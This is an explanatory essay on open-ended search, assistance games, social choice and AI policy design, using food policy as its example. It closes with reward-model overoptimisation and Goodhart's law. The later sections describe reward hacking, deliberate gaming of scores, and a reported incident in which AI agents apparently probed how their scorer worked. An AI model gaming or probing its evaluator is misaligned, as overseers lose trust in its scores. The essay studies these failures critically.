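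MAP-Elites could help when goals conflict. Suppose a ministry used it to sort food programmes into a grid by the calories and farm income they provide, keeping the cheapest programme in each cell. The compromise in Vamplew and colleagues' argument, which no weighted sum could select, would have its own cell. The ministry would still have to choose a cell, but it could weigh its goals after seeing what each option would cost. It would need a reliable way to measure every programme's calories, farm income and cost.

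### Systems that invent their own tasks

A search can also run out of interesting things to do because its environment never changes. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, addressed this by letting a program create obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers as it trained them. POET starts with flat ground and does three things:

- It alters existing courses to make new ones, and keeps a new course only if its walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy. The most unusual courses get priority.
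- It trains a separate walker on each course.
- It regularly tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker when a visitor does better.

The third step produced a good example of a stepping stone. On flat ground, a walker learned to shuffle without fully standing up. A copy moved to a course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand and jump. When POET moved that copy back to flat ground, the walker improved further and reached a score of 349. The original shuffling gait reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

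Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers directly on each of three difficult courses that POET had created and solved. A walker needed 230 points to pass, but the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles because they lost 100 points for falling. Training walkers on a single path of gradually harder courses didn't reach POET's hardest courses either. When the researchers turned off the exchange of walkers, POET solved none of the courses in its most difficult category.

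This is good evidence that useful skills can come from unexpected sources. But people chose the types of obstacle and wrote the reward for walking. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original test was limited and lacked a general measure of open-ended progress. A similar program could invent droughts and price shocks for a farm policy to cope with, but it would still need a way to score how well the policy coped.

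### What counts as open-ended

In this field, "open-ended" describes a process that keeps producing new things, rather than a problem without a complete scoring rule. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable to an observer trying to predict what comes next.

Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The two conditions are:

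Novel: for any t and any later T, some T′ after T has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

For example, an engineering student might see ten aircraft designs, then predict the twentieth with an error of 5 and the fortieth with an error of 8. The designs are getting further from what the student knows, so they are novel. If seeing five more designs reduces the error on the twentieth to 3, the student is learning from them. A mouse would learn nothing from the same designs, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them.

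The second condition rules out noise. Random static on a television is unpredictable, but nothing about it is new once a viewer has learned its distribution. If someone keeps switching at random between unrelated channels, the viewer always sees something new, but earlier channels don't help predict later ones.

By this definition, the AlphaGo programs are open-ended, because they kept finding strategies that experts found surprising and could learn from. Hughes and colleagues stress that this success was narrow and can't by itself lead to new science. They also discuss AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion simulated tasks, whose new abilities began to level off after about a month.

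The definition does not require the output to be useful. A system could design increasingly strange diets that a nutritionist found surprising and instructive but that did not improve anyone's nutrition. What counts as interesting depends on how the observer measures error, so the observer's judgement has to take the place of a score.

### Systems of 2025 and 2026

Recent systems usually let a language model propose the changes. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a program that builds an archive of coding agents, which are AI programs that write software. Agents from the archive modify their own code, and a new version joins if it runs and can still edit software. The program keeps earlier agents even after it finds better ones, because they may lead to further improvements. However, the agents can't change how the archive works or how the program chooses which agents to modify. According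 to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents made the modification procedure itself editable and improved performance in several domains.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the success of an agent's whole line of descendants. This is a sensible way to value a stepping stone, but it requires a way to score the descendants, which programmers can provide for software by writing tests.

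Another system reduces the need to define categories of behaviour in advance. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) evolves language models and their tasks together, and describes each model by its skill at the tasks. This description grows whenever the system adds a task. The system rewards a model for differing from those that perform better, so it too depends on scoring performance.

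Sustaining novelty has been difficult even with these tools. *QD-Rec* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether each new recommendation differs enough from earlier ones. Its archive kept growing, but the average difference between entries changed little after about 100 evaluations, probably because new entries filled gaps in the range the archive already covered. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), the highest-scoring searches eventually lost their variety. *CURIO* (2026) generally maintained more varied code than a rival method on six mathematical tasks, but according to the paper, differently written programs may not contain different mathematical ideas.

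### Who picks out what is useful?

If a system produces thousands of new things, somebody still has to find the good ones, so much of the evaluation moves from the start of the search to the end. In the maze, finding them was easy because the program could check whether a robot had reached the goal. A search for new drugs might produce 10,000 unusual molecules, and a company could afford to test only a few of them in patients.

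In reply, Lehman and Stanley suggest requiring every candidate to meet a minimum standard, or using novelty search to find a rough solution and then a conventional objective to improve it. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes a search that a person's choices help guide, so nobody has to define beforehand what would be valuable.

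Hughes and colleagues suggest using language models to select promising ideas as well as generate them, since the models capture what people find interesting. This would take less human labour and should help to filter out ideas that are new but pointless, such as paying a subsidy only on Tuesdays. But it again relies on a learned judge, this time one trained on past human writing. If the stepping stones to a solution really do look unpromising, such a judge may reject them for the same reason that people would.

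Systems that search data for scientific findings already face this problem. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) compares several, including one that favours surprising results and another that uses a language model to score whether a finding is valid and non-trivial. Neither criterion shows that a finding will help a patient. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses physical experiments in its work on new therapies, and the results inform the next round of decisions. Experiments are a stronger test, but they limit the speed of selection to the pace of laboratory work.

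The case for searching for novelty is strongest where trying an idea takes little time or money and good ideas are easy to recognise. A system could use this approach to suggest molecules or crop varieties that a goal-directed search would miss, but it helps much less in deciding which of them to give to people.

### Treating the goal as unknown

Russell starts from a different problem, which is that a machine certain of its objective has no reason to consult anyone about it, even if the objective leaves out something important. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which he wrote with three colleagues, proposes an alternative now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows the reward function that determines it. The robot starts with a set of possible reward functions and a probability for each. Both players do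 better if the robot learns which one is right, so the person has a reason to teach it.

Silver and Sutton also let user feedback adjust a reward, but their agent maximises the current version as though it were correct. In an assistance game, the robot takes its uncertainty about the reward into account when deciding what to do.

People often do write down a reward, and Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, explain how a machine can treat it as evidence instead of a final instruction. They assume that a designer probably chose a reward because it produced good behaviour in the situations where the designer tested it:

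P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(βV)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those tests, and β measures how well the designer chooses rewards. Working backwards with Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible true reward. If a feature never appeared in the tests, the written reward provides no evidence about how much the designer cares about it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot whose designer tests it on grass and dirt and forgets about lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into lava, because the reward includes no penalty for it. With inverse reward design, the robot treats the value of lava as unknown and chooses the route with the best result under the worst plausible reward. In simple simulated worlds, it reliably avoided the lava. The method worked less well when the robot first had to classify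 each type of ground and sometimes mistook lava for the target.

The drawback of planning for the worst is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking the designer to be an important part of the solution.

Here is how that might work on a farm, with invented figures. A designer rewards a system for large harvests and tests it where rain is plentiful. The system then runs on a dry farm, where it could raise the harvest by pumping groundwater. The written reward doesn't cover groundwater, and the system assigns a 50% probability to the farmer minding if it is drained. Asking the farmer a question takes up time, which counts as a loss of 1 point.

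| | Farmer doesn't mind | Farmer minds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | +10 | −30 | −10 |
| Don't pump | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | +9 | −1 | +4 |

A system that took its reward literally would calculate an expected reward of 10 points and start pumping. The uncertain system asks first, without needing a separate rule to do so. It would stop asking once it calculated a probability of about 97% that the farmer didn't mind, so false confidence would be dangerous.

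This is real progress on the problem in Simon's architect example, because the system no longer automatically gives zero value to a requirement the designer left out. But the system must be able to consider that requirement, and a farm system with no concept of groundwater won't ask about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method can't be expected to work well unless the possibilities it considers include something close to the true reward.

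### What people's behaviour reveals

The main objection is that people's behaviour is weak evidence of what they want. Suppose a farmer pumps groundwater every summer. She may care more about this year's harvest than about the aquifer, she may not know the water table is falling, or she may hate draining the aquifer but have a loan to repay. These explanations call for different kinds of help, and watching her pump for another ten summers won't show which is right.

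To infer a person's goal, a machine needs a model of how the person's actions depart from it. Inverse reward design uses a simple model in which designers make random errors. Real errors are often systematic, as when every designer in a wet country forgets about drought.

Supporters reply that the models can improve and that people can deliberately show what they want. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve assistance games that no longer assumes the person is perfectly rational. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) uses models from cognitive science and notes that people who want a helpful robot have a reason to act in ways that reveal what they want. The farmer could pump less for a week to show that she cares about the water, or say so. *Corrigible Assistance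 in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for cases where one step removes the robot's uncertainty.

This reply works well when the person understands the task and knows what she wants. *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions the second condition. It argues that some values can't be compared, in which case there is no true reward function for the machine to find. A machine that is unsure which reward function a person has still assumes that she has one. The standard game also includes only one person, while a region has millions who disagree.

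The first condition matters just as much for disease and hunger. A farmer can tell the system whether she minds a falling water table, but not whether an untried planting date will raise her harvest.

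## The case that the main obstacles are disagreement and slow institutions

An AI system that could predict exactly what any food policy would do, and knew exactly what every person in the region wanted, would be far beyond any that exists. It still couldn't tell a government which policy is best when people want different things, and it couldn't make ministries, courts and farmers act on the government's decision. Some researchers therefore expect that better learning won't help with the hardest part of problems like hunger.

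### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, called a problem tame when the solver has a clear mission and can tell whether the problem is solved, as in finding a checkmate in five moves. They called nearly all public policy questions wicked, meaning tricky or malignant rather than immoral. Five of the ten features they listed directly concern scoring. The table applies these five to hunger and to what AlphaGo Zero relied on.

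| Feature of a wicked problem | In a campaign against hunger | What a self-learning system loses |
|---|---|---|
| It has no definitive formulation | The cause may be low wages, poor harvests, war or bad roads, and each suggests a different remedy | A fixed set of situations and moves, and a quantity to reward |
| It has no stopping rule | A region can always prepare better for the next drought | The end of the game, when the result comes in |
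| Solutions are better or worse, not true or false | Farmers and townspeople judge cheap grain differently, and neither group's verdict is final | A rule that decides who won |
| No test of a solution is immediate or final | A subsidy changes what farmers plant for years afterwards | A reliable label for earlier actions |
| Every attempt has consequences | A failed policy leaves families hungry | Millions of practice games |

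Rittel and Webber illustrated the first feature with poverty. Planners who blame poverty on poor skills will propose better schools, and those who blame poor health will propose better clinics. Each explanation already contains a solution, so planners can't finish describing the problem before they start to solve it. Before an optimising program such as AlphaGo Zero can start searching, someone has to give it a set of possible actions, a list of constraints and a measure of performance. Rittel and Webber called setting these up "the wicked part of the problem", and thought it probably mattered more than the search.

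They also described a city that hires more police to reduce crime. Arrests go up, and offences keep rising, but slightly more slowly than the economy grows. Supporters can point to the arrests or argue that crime would otherwise have risen faster. An AI system rewarded for arrests would learn to hire more police, while one rewarded for fewer offences might learn the opposite from the same events.

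Rittel and Webber overstated the fifth feature when they wrote that planners have no opportunity to learn by trial and error. A ministry can provide school meals in 50 towns and compare the children's growth with that in 50 similar towns without them. This still provides far fewer trials than the millions of games AlphaGo Zero played, and the result may not hold elsewhere. Rittel and Webber warned other cities against simply copying San Francisco's subway, because commuters' habits might differ.

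Rittel and Webber did not regard every public problem as wicked. They credited experts with providing clean water and sewers and nearly eliminating dread diseases during a period when most people seemed to agree on what needed doing. By that standard, much of the work of developing a malaria vaccine is tame, though deciding who should pay for it is a wicked problem.

### Combining people's goals into one score

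An obvious way to handle disagreement is to ask people what they want and combine the answers. This can fail with only three people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rank three uses of a food budget:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Grain subsidy | School meals | Irrigation |
| Ben | School meals | Irrigation | Grain subsidy |
| Carla | Irrigation | Grain subsidy | School meals |

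Ana and Carla prefer the subsidy to school meals, so it wins that vote by 2 to 1. School meals beat irrigation by 2 to 1, and irrigation beats the subsidy by 2 to 1. A reward r that matched these votes would need

r(subsidy) > r(meals) > r(irrigation) > r(subsidy)

which is impossible. Each person has a perfectly consistent ranking, but the majority goes round in a circle. If the three vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the policy.

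A reward model would hide this circle, as it hides other disagreements among raters. Its best fit to these votes would give all three options the same score, as if the group were indifferent, even though two of the three people would prefer the same alternative to whichever option the system chose.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and produce a ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

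- It works for any rankings that people might have.
- The group's ranking is complete and never goes round in a circle.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No one person's preferences always decide the group's.

Groups can still make decisions if they relax one of the theorem's conditions. If the only question is the size of a subsidy, and everyone prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, the middle person's ideal beats every other amount in a majority vote. But when people disagree about subsidies, school meals and irrigation all at once, their views seldom fit on a single scale.

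Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second relaxes the fourth condition. Ana, Ben and Carla's three options then tie on three points each. If irrigation proves impossible and they drop it, the subsidy beats school meals, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

Arrow's rules also use only rankings, so another way out is to ask how strongly people feel. Suppose each person marks every option out of 10:

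| | Grain subsidy | School meals | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Carla | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 18 | 16 |

School meals win, but we have to assume that a mark of 8 means the same to Ana as to Ben. Carla also has a reason to lie, because if she gives the subsidy 10 instead of 5, it wins with 20 and she avoids her last choice. Ranked voting has a similar weakness. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of AI-designed social rules, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) explain that strategic voting is inevitable under ranked voting unless the system has another defect, such as a dictator, a restricted set of options or circular preferences.

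So a designer can give a society a score only after choosing which of these defects to accept. That choice is political, and the designer can't settle it by adding more training data.

### A tax policy learned from a formula

Two research teams have trained AI systems to set policy for small artificial societies. In the first, the researchers chose the score themselves. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, simulated a world in which four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Some workers earn more than others from building. Each worker learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

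u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the worker's money, L is the total labour done, and η, a positive number, makes each extra coin worth less to a worker who already has many.

A planner, also a neural network, sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally. In one version, its reward is the change in

social welfare = equality × productivity

Productivity is the workers' total income before tax, and equality rises as the gap between their incomes narrows. In another version, the planner maximises an average of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to workers with low incomes.

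Training the workers and the planner at the same time is unstable, because every change in taxes changes what the workers should do. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the penalty for labour, and then taxes. They began with highly random tax rates, so the workers learned to respond to many different taxes before the planner settled on any.

They compared the results with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how much those incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy where everyone makes a single decision, the planner learned rates close to the formula's. In one four-worker world with trade and building, it beat the formula by 8% on the weighted average of utilities and by 12% on equality times productivity. The workers also learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another.

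The simulated workers and planner did not copy humans, so this is self-learning applied to a social question. But people chose the score, which multiplies equality by productivity. That choice reflects a strong opinion that a 1% rise in equality makes up for a loss of about 1% in output. An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports 47% more equality than a free market and 11% less productivity, which multiply to a welfare gain of about 31%. The simulation does not test whether people would accept that exchange.

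Few governments would propose the tax rates that the planner set in the original study. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, its marginal rates were above 50% at every level of income, and the highest, up to 80%, fell on people with lower incomes.

The workers in Zheng and colleagues' simulation can't object to policy by voting, forming parties or leaving the country. *Social Environment Design* (2024) notes that the planner's goal is fixed, with no vote on it. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to any real economy. A follow-up paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), applied the method to the balance between deaths and jobs in the Covid-19 pandemic. It likewise calls the work a proof of concept and rejects its use in actual policymaking.

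### A policy trained to win votes

The second team let the people affected supply the score. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four people play an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players.

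The choice of rule is a small version of an old political argument. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while each of the others has 2 coins and puts in both. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6, and three traditional rules divide it as follows:

| | Coins put in | Equal shares | In proportion to coins put in | In proportion to the fraction of one's coins put in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
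| Rich player receives | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Each poorer player receives | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

Koster and colleagues call these strict egalitarian, libertarian and liberal egalitarian. When the fund is shared equally, a player who puts in one coin gets only 0.4 of it back, so people learn to keep their money and live off the others' contributions. The libertarian rule removes that temptation but preserves the gap between rich and poor. The liberal egalitarian rule favours the poor but gives the rich player little reason to contribute, so less money goes into the fund.

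To find a more popular rule, the team trained neural networks to imitate the choices of people who had already played. Another network learned by reinforcement learning to divide the fund so as to win these simulated players' votes. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. The team used the new data to improve the simulated players and repeated the process.

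The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, with no reliable difference between the two. The AI's rule mostly rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

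Koster and colleagues also spent about an hour training 61 former players to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Among 244 new players, 62.4% preferred the AI to the trained players.

The team also trained a version without human examples, using simulated players that maximised their own earnings. When the starting amounts were unequal, this version gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. Overall, 57.2% of 736 people preferred the version trained on human play, although the two versions did equally well when everyone started with the same amount. However, Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later study in which a rule learned with simulated players worked with real ones, so human data may not always be necessary.

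The experiment avoids much of what makes politics difficult. Each vote was between two rules, so the group's preferences couldn't be circular. Nobody could gain by voting strategically, because a rule's chance of governing the bonus rounds equalled its share of the group's votes. Circular preferences could have appeared in an earlier tournament among many possible rules, which Koster and colleagues held to choose a rival for training, but they found none. This is mildly encouraging, since it shows that disagreement doesn't always lead to Arrow's problem.

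The players were anonymous strangers in Britain and the United States who could earn up to £8. They had no political parties, no property to defend and no chance to discuss the rules with each other. A majority could also have used the vote against a minority, so Koster and colleagues suggest building protections for minorities into the AI's objective, like those in law. They present their method as a way to develop proposals for elected representatives to consider, and don't support an "AI government".

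Later systems have reduced the role of researchers. Tacchetti and colleagues' HCMD-zero starts with a random way of dividing the fund, collects people's votes, trains simulated players on them and improves the rule. After about seven rounds it was more popular than strong rules that people had designed. Other researchers now use language models as the citizens. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model set taxes with better results than three other systems, including Saez's, but only in simulation. *LLM Economist* (2025) has 100 simulated workers who respond to a planner's tax rates, and it includes experiments with simulated voting, though a vote among language models can't confer the consent of real voters.

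In 2025, Tacchetti's team, which includes people who worked on both original experiments, still described the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage. They also acknowledge that training on votes leaves out deliberation, institutions and leadership. A popular idea for reducing hunger needs all three to get food to people.

### How fast institutions can change

Even when people agree on a policy, carrying it out can take years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that such delays will largely determine how quickly AI has an effect. They distinguish between inventing a technology, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt it. The legal review site Jotwell illustrates these stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and law firms everywhere using the tool. In Narayanan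 and Kapoor's view, most progress in AI so far has been in invention.

Hospitals and regulators slow the later stages because they want evidence that a system is safe before they trust it with patients. Organisations also have to change how they work, as factories did to make good use of electricity. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan noted that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

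Narayanan also argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so further progress depends on adoption. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. This is a serious problem for Silver and Sutton's proposal that AI learn from measured results. A farming assistant can learn only from farmers who follow its advice, and few will do so until the assistant has a good record.

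Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agrees that such limits exist but expects AI to get round many of them. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) asks what extra intelligence is worth when something else is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots, as he puts it in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive guide to the essay, lists his five limiting factors:

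- Experiments take time.
- Some problems need data that nobody has yet.
- Some systems are inherently complex.
- People may resist a change, or have to take part in it.
- Physical laws set hard limits.

Amodei thinks these factors limit AI heavily at first but that it increasingly finds ways around them, except for physical laws. AI can't speed up an experiment on live animals, but it might invent a laboratory method that makes the animals unnecessary. He predicted that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He was less confident about poverty, because economies are complex and human constraints matter more there. His dream scenario was growth of 20% a year in developing countries, half from the spread of new technologies and half from better economic decisions made with AI.

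The disagreement is therefore mainly about how long the limits will last, and I think that depends on the kind of limit. Replacing a slow laboratory test with a fast one takes nothing away from anybody. But if farmers refuse a new seed, or voters reject a subsidy, the delay comes from their right to say no. An AI could end that delay only by persuading them, offering something they like better, or overriding them.

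Both sides have since restated their views. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their thesis would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power "are (and should be) external". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, he writes that AI may be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. However, in his 2024 essay he expected such a loop to have a smaller effect than people might imagine, because intelligence brings diminishing returns. So even if AI develops as he forecasts, it would remain uncertain how quickly the rest of the world will change.

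*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI could have gradual effects at first and still turn out to be unlike earlier technologies. That is a fair point, since a slow start is compatible with either view. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise forecasts in which a sufficiently general AI does away with human institutions and leaves only progress. People also use institutions to settle who gets what food, and they would still disagree about that if AI replaced a ministry.

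### What happened when coding became faster

In software development, researchers have measured a large gain at one step of a longer process. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It combined records of their work with data on their AI use, and used matched comparisons to estimate what changed when they adopted each kind of AI tool.

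Commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative rise reached 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own. But software releases rose by only about 30%, according to *Code vs. ship*, asset manager Robeco's note on the study. Across four major app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage.

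They attribute the gap between code and releases to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither could replace the other at all. A standard economic formula with that elasticity shows how strong the effect can be. If AI's contribution, A, and human effort, H, have equal weight, then

output = (½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

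AI (A) and human effort (H) both start at 1, so output is 1. If A rises by 180% to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI would raise output by no more than 26%. The equal weights are invented, and the limit would be higher if human effort had a smaller weight.

Both sides can find support in these results. Amodei's supporters could reply that people are still learning to use the tools, and that AI will take over more of the testing and reviewing that now hold up releases. If so, releases should start to catch up with commits. But this wouldn't explain why total usage stayed flat while the number of apps grew. People have limited time for apps, however many are written. Rapid change is also easier in software, because most apps, unlike new drugs, don't need a regulator's approval before release.

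## Does a substitute score stay reliable when a system optimises it?

Judging by the GitHub study, a company that rewarded programmers for commits would pay for a lot of work that made little difference to users. Every substitute for a missing score carries some of this risk, because each is a proxy, whether it is a heart-rate reading, a rubric or a learned judge's opinion. Supporters of the five views disagree about how serious the risk is. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice a bad reward and correct it in time, while Byrnes expects correction to fail once a system is capable enough. Researchers can partly test how serious the risk is by training a system on a proxy and measuring real quality separately.

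### Goodhart's law and its four causes

The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the modern wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law doesn't explain why this happens or how quickly. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four causes, which Gao and colleagues apply to reward models.

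One cause is that choosing the highest score also selects lucky errors. Suppose researchers grow 1,000 varieties of wheat on one plot each and pick the variety with the largest harvest. It is probably a good variety, but it probably also had a good plot. If the score is the true value X plus an independent error Z, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, then

expected true value = score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

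If yields vary as much between plots as between varieties, a variety that scores 3 tonnes above average has a true yield only about 1.5 tonnes above it. Under these assumptions, a higher score still indicates a better variety, so lucky errors can't make real quality fall as scores rise.

A substitute score can become unreliable in extreme cases. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better. Training against it then produces answers far longer than any in the reward model's data, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think this kind of failure is the main reason real quality eventually declined in their experiments.

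A proxy can also rest on a mistaken belief about what causes the outcome. Farms with tractors might have larger harvests mainly because richer farmers can afford both tractors and fertiliser. A system rewarded for the number of tractors would buy more of them, but harvests would rise much less than the gap between farms with and without tractors had implied.

The fourth cause is deliberate gaming, where the system manipulates the score itself. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the behaviour of the OpenAI agents in July's Hugging Face incident seemed aimed mainly at finding out how their scorer worked.

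### How real quality rises and then falls

Measuring these effects with human raters would have taken a great many ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They treated the scores of this "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion weights, as the truth. They used it to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of these proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

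They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model's weights. Both methods move the system away from its starting policy, and a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far. Gao and colleagues call its square root d. For best-of-n sampling,

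d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

so picking the best of 10 answers gives a d of about 1.2, and picking the best of 1,000 gives about 2.4. If the starting policy's quality counts as 0, the gold scores closely followed these formulas:

best of n: real quality = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: real quality = d(α − β log d)

Broadly, α describes the gain from following the proxy, and β describes how much its faults cost as the system moves further away. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first formula gives:

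| d | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real quality | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = α/2β = 5. By d = 10 the gain has gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than before optimisation. The proxy's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline.

With these values, though, nobody would reach the peak, because a d of 5 requires picking the best of nearly 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, a d of about 3.2. With a worse proxy, where β is 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, which takes only about 150 answers.

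Reinforcement learning can move much further from its starting point because each training step builds on the last. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the second formula gives a peak quality of 1.36 when d is about 2.7, and quality returns to zero when d is about 7.4. These figures aren't comparable with those for best-of-n sampling, since each method has its own α and β. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed a larger d than best-of-n sampling to improve the answers, and also to make them worse.

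Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxy did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same d as one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring about larger systems, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

### Whether the curves hold for newer models

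*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the second formula on methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well when quality was measured by GPT-4's choices. Correcting for the length of answers didn't fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

In a newer test with models from 2024 and 2025, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026) treated the scores of a reward model with 70 billion weights as the true measure of quality. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, and recorded the highest true quality its choices reached at any number of answers.

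That peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This is because M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers. The most a system can do is pick the best of those, and the best of a large group improves very slowly as the group grows. By the simplest form of this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the peak by only about 41%.

In the main test, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57.1% for a formula in which quality grows in proportion to M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Growth was still slow when about a third of the labels were wrong. Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule that developers should let a system move further from its starting policy only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows.

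The main idea of 2022 has therefore lasted, but human raters have still not replaced the gold model as the standard of truth. Aouad and colleagues also chose or reweighted existing answers instead of training the language model. If the rule holds for human raters, a ministry can't make a judge of food policy much more robust just by collecting more opinions of the same kind.

### When it is safe to maximise a proxy

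Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can be certain that raising a proxy reward will never lower the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy can still score two policies equally when one is better under the true reward.

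"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that if a system can choose from all possible policies, a proxy is unhackable, meaning that raising its score never lowers the true reward, only if it gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

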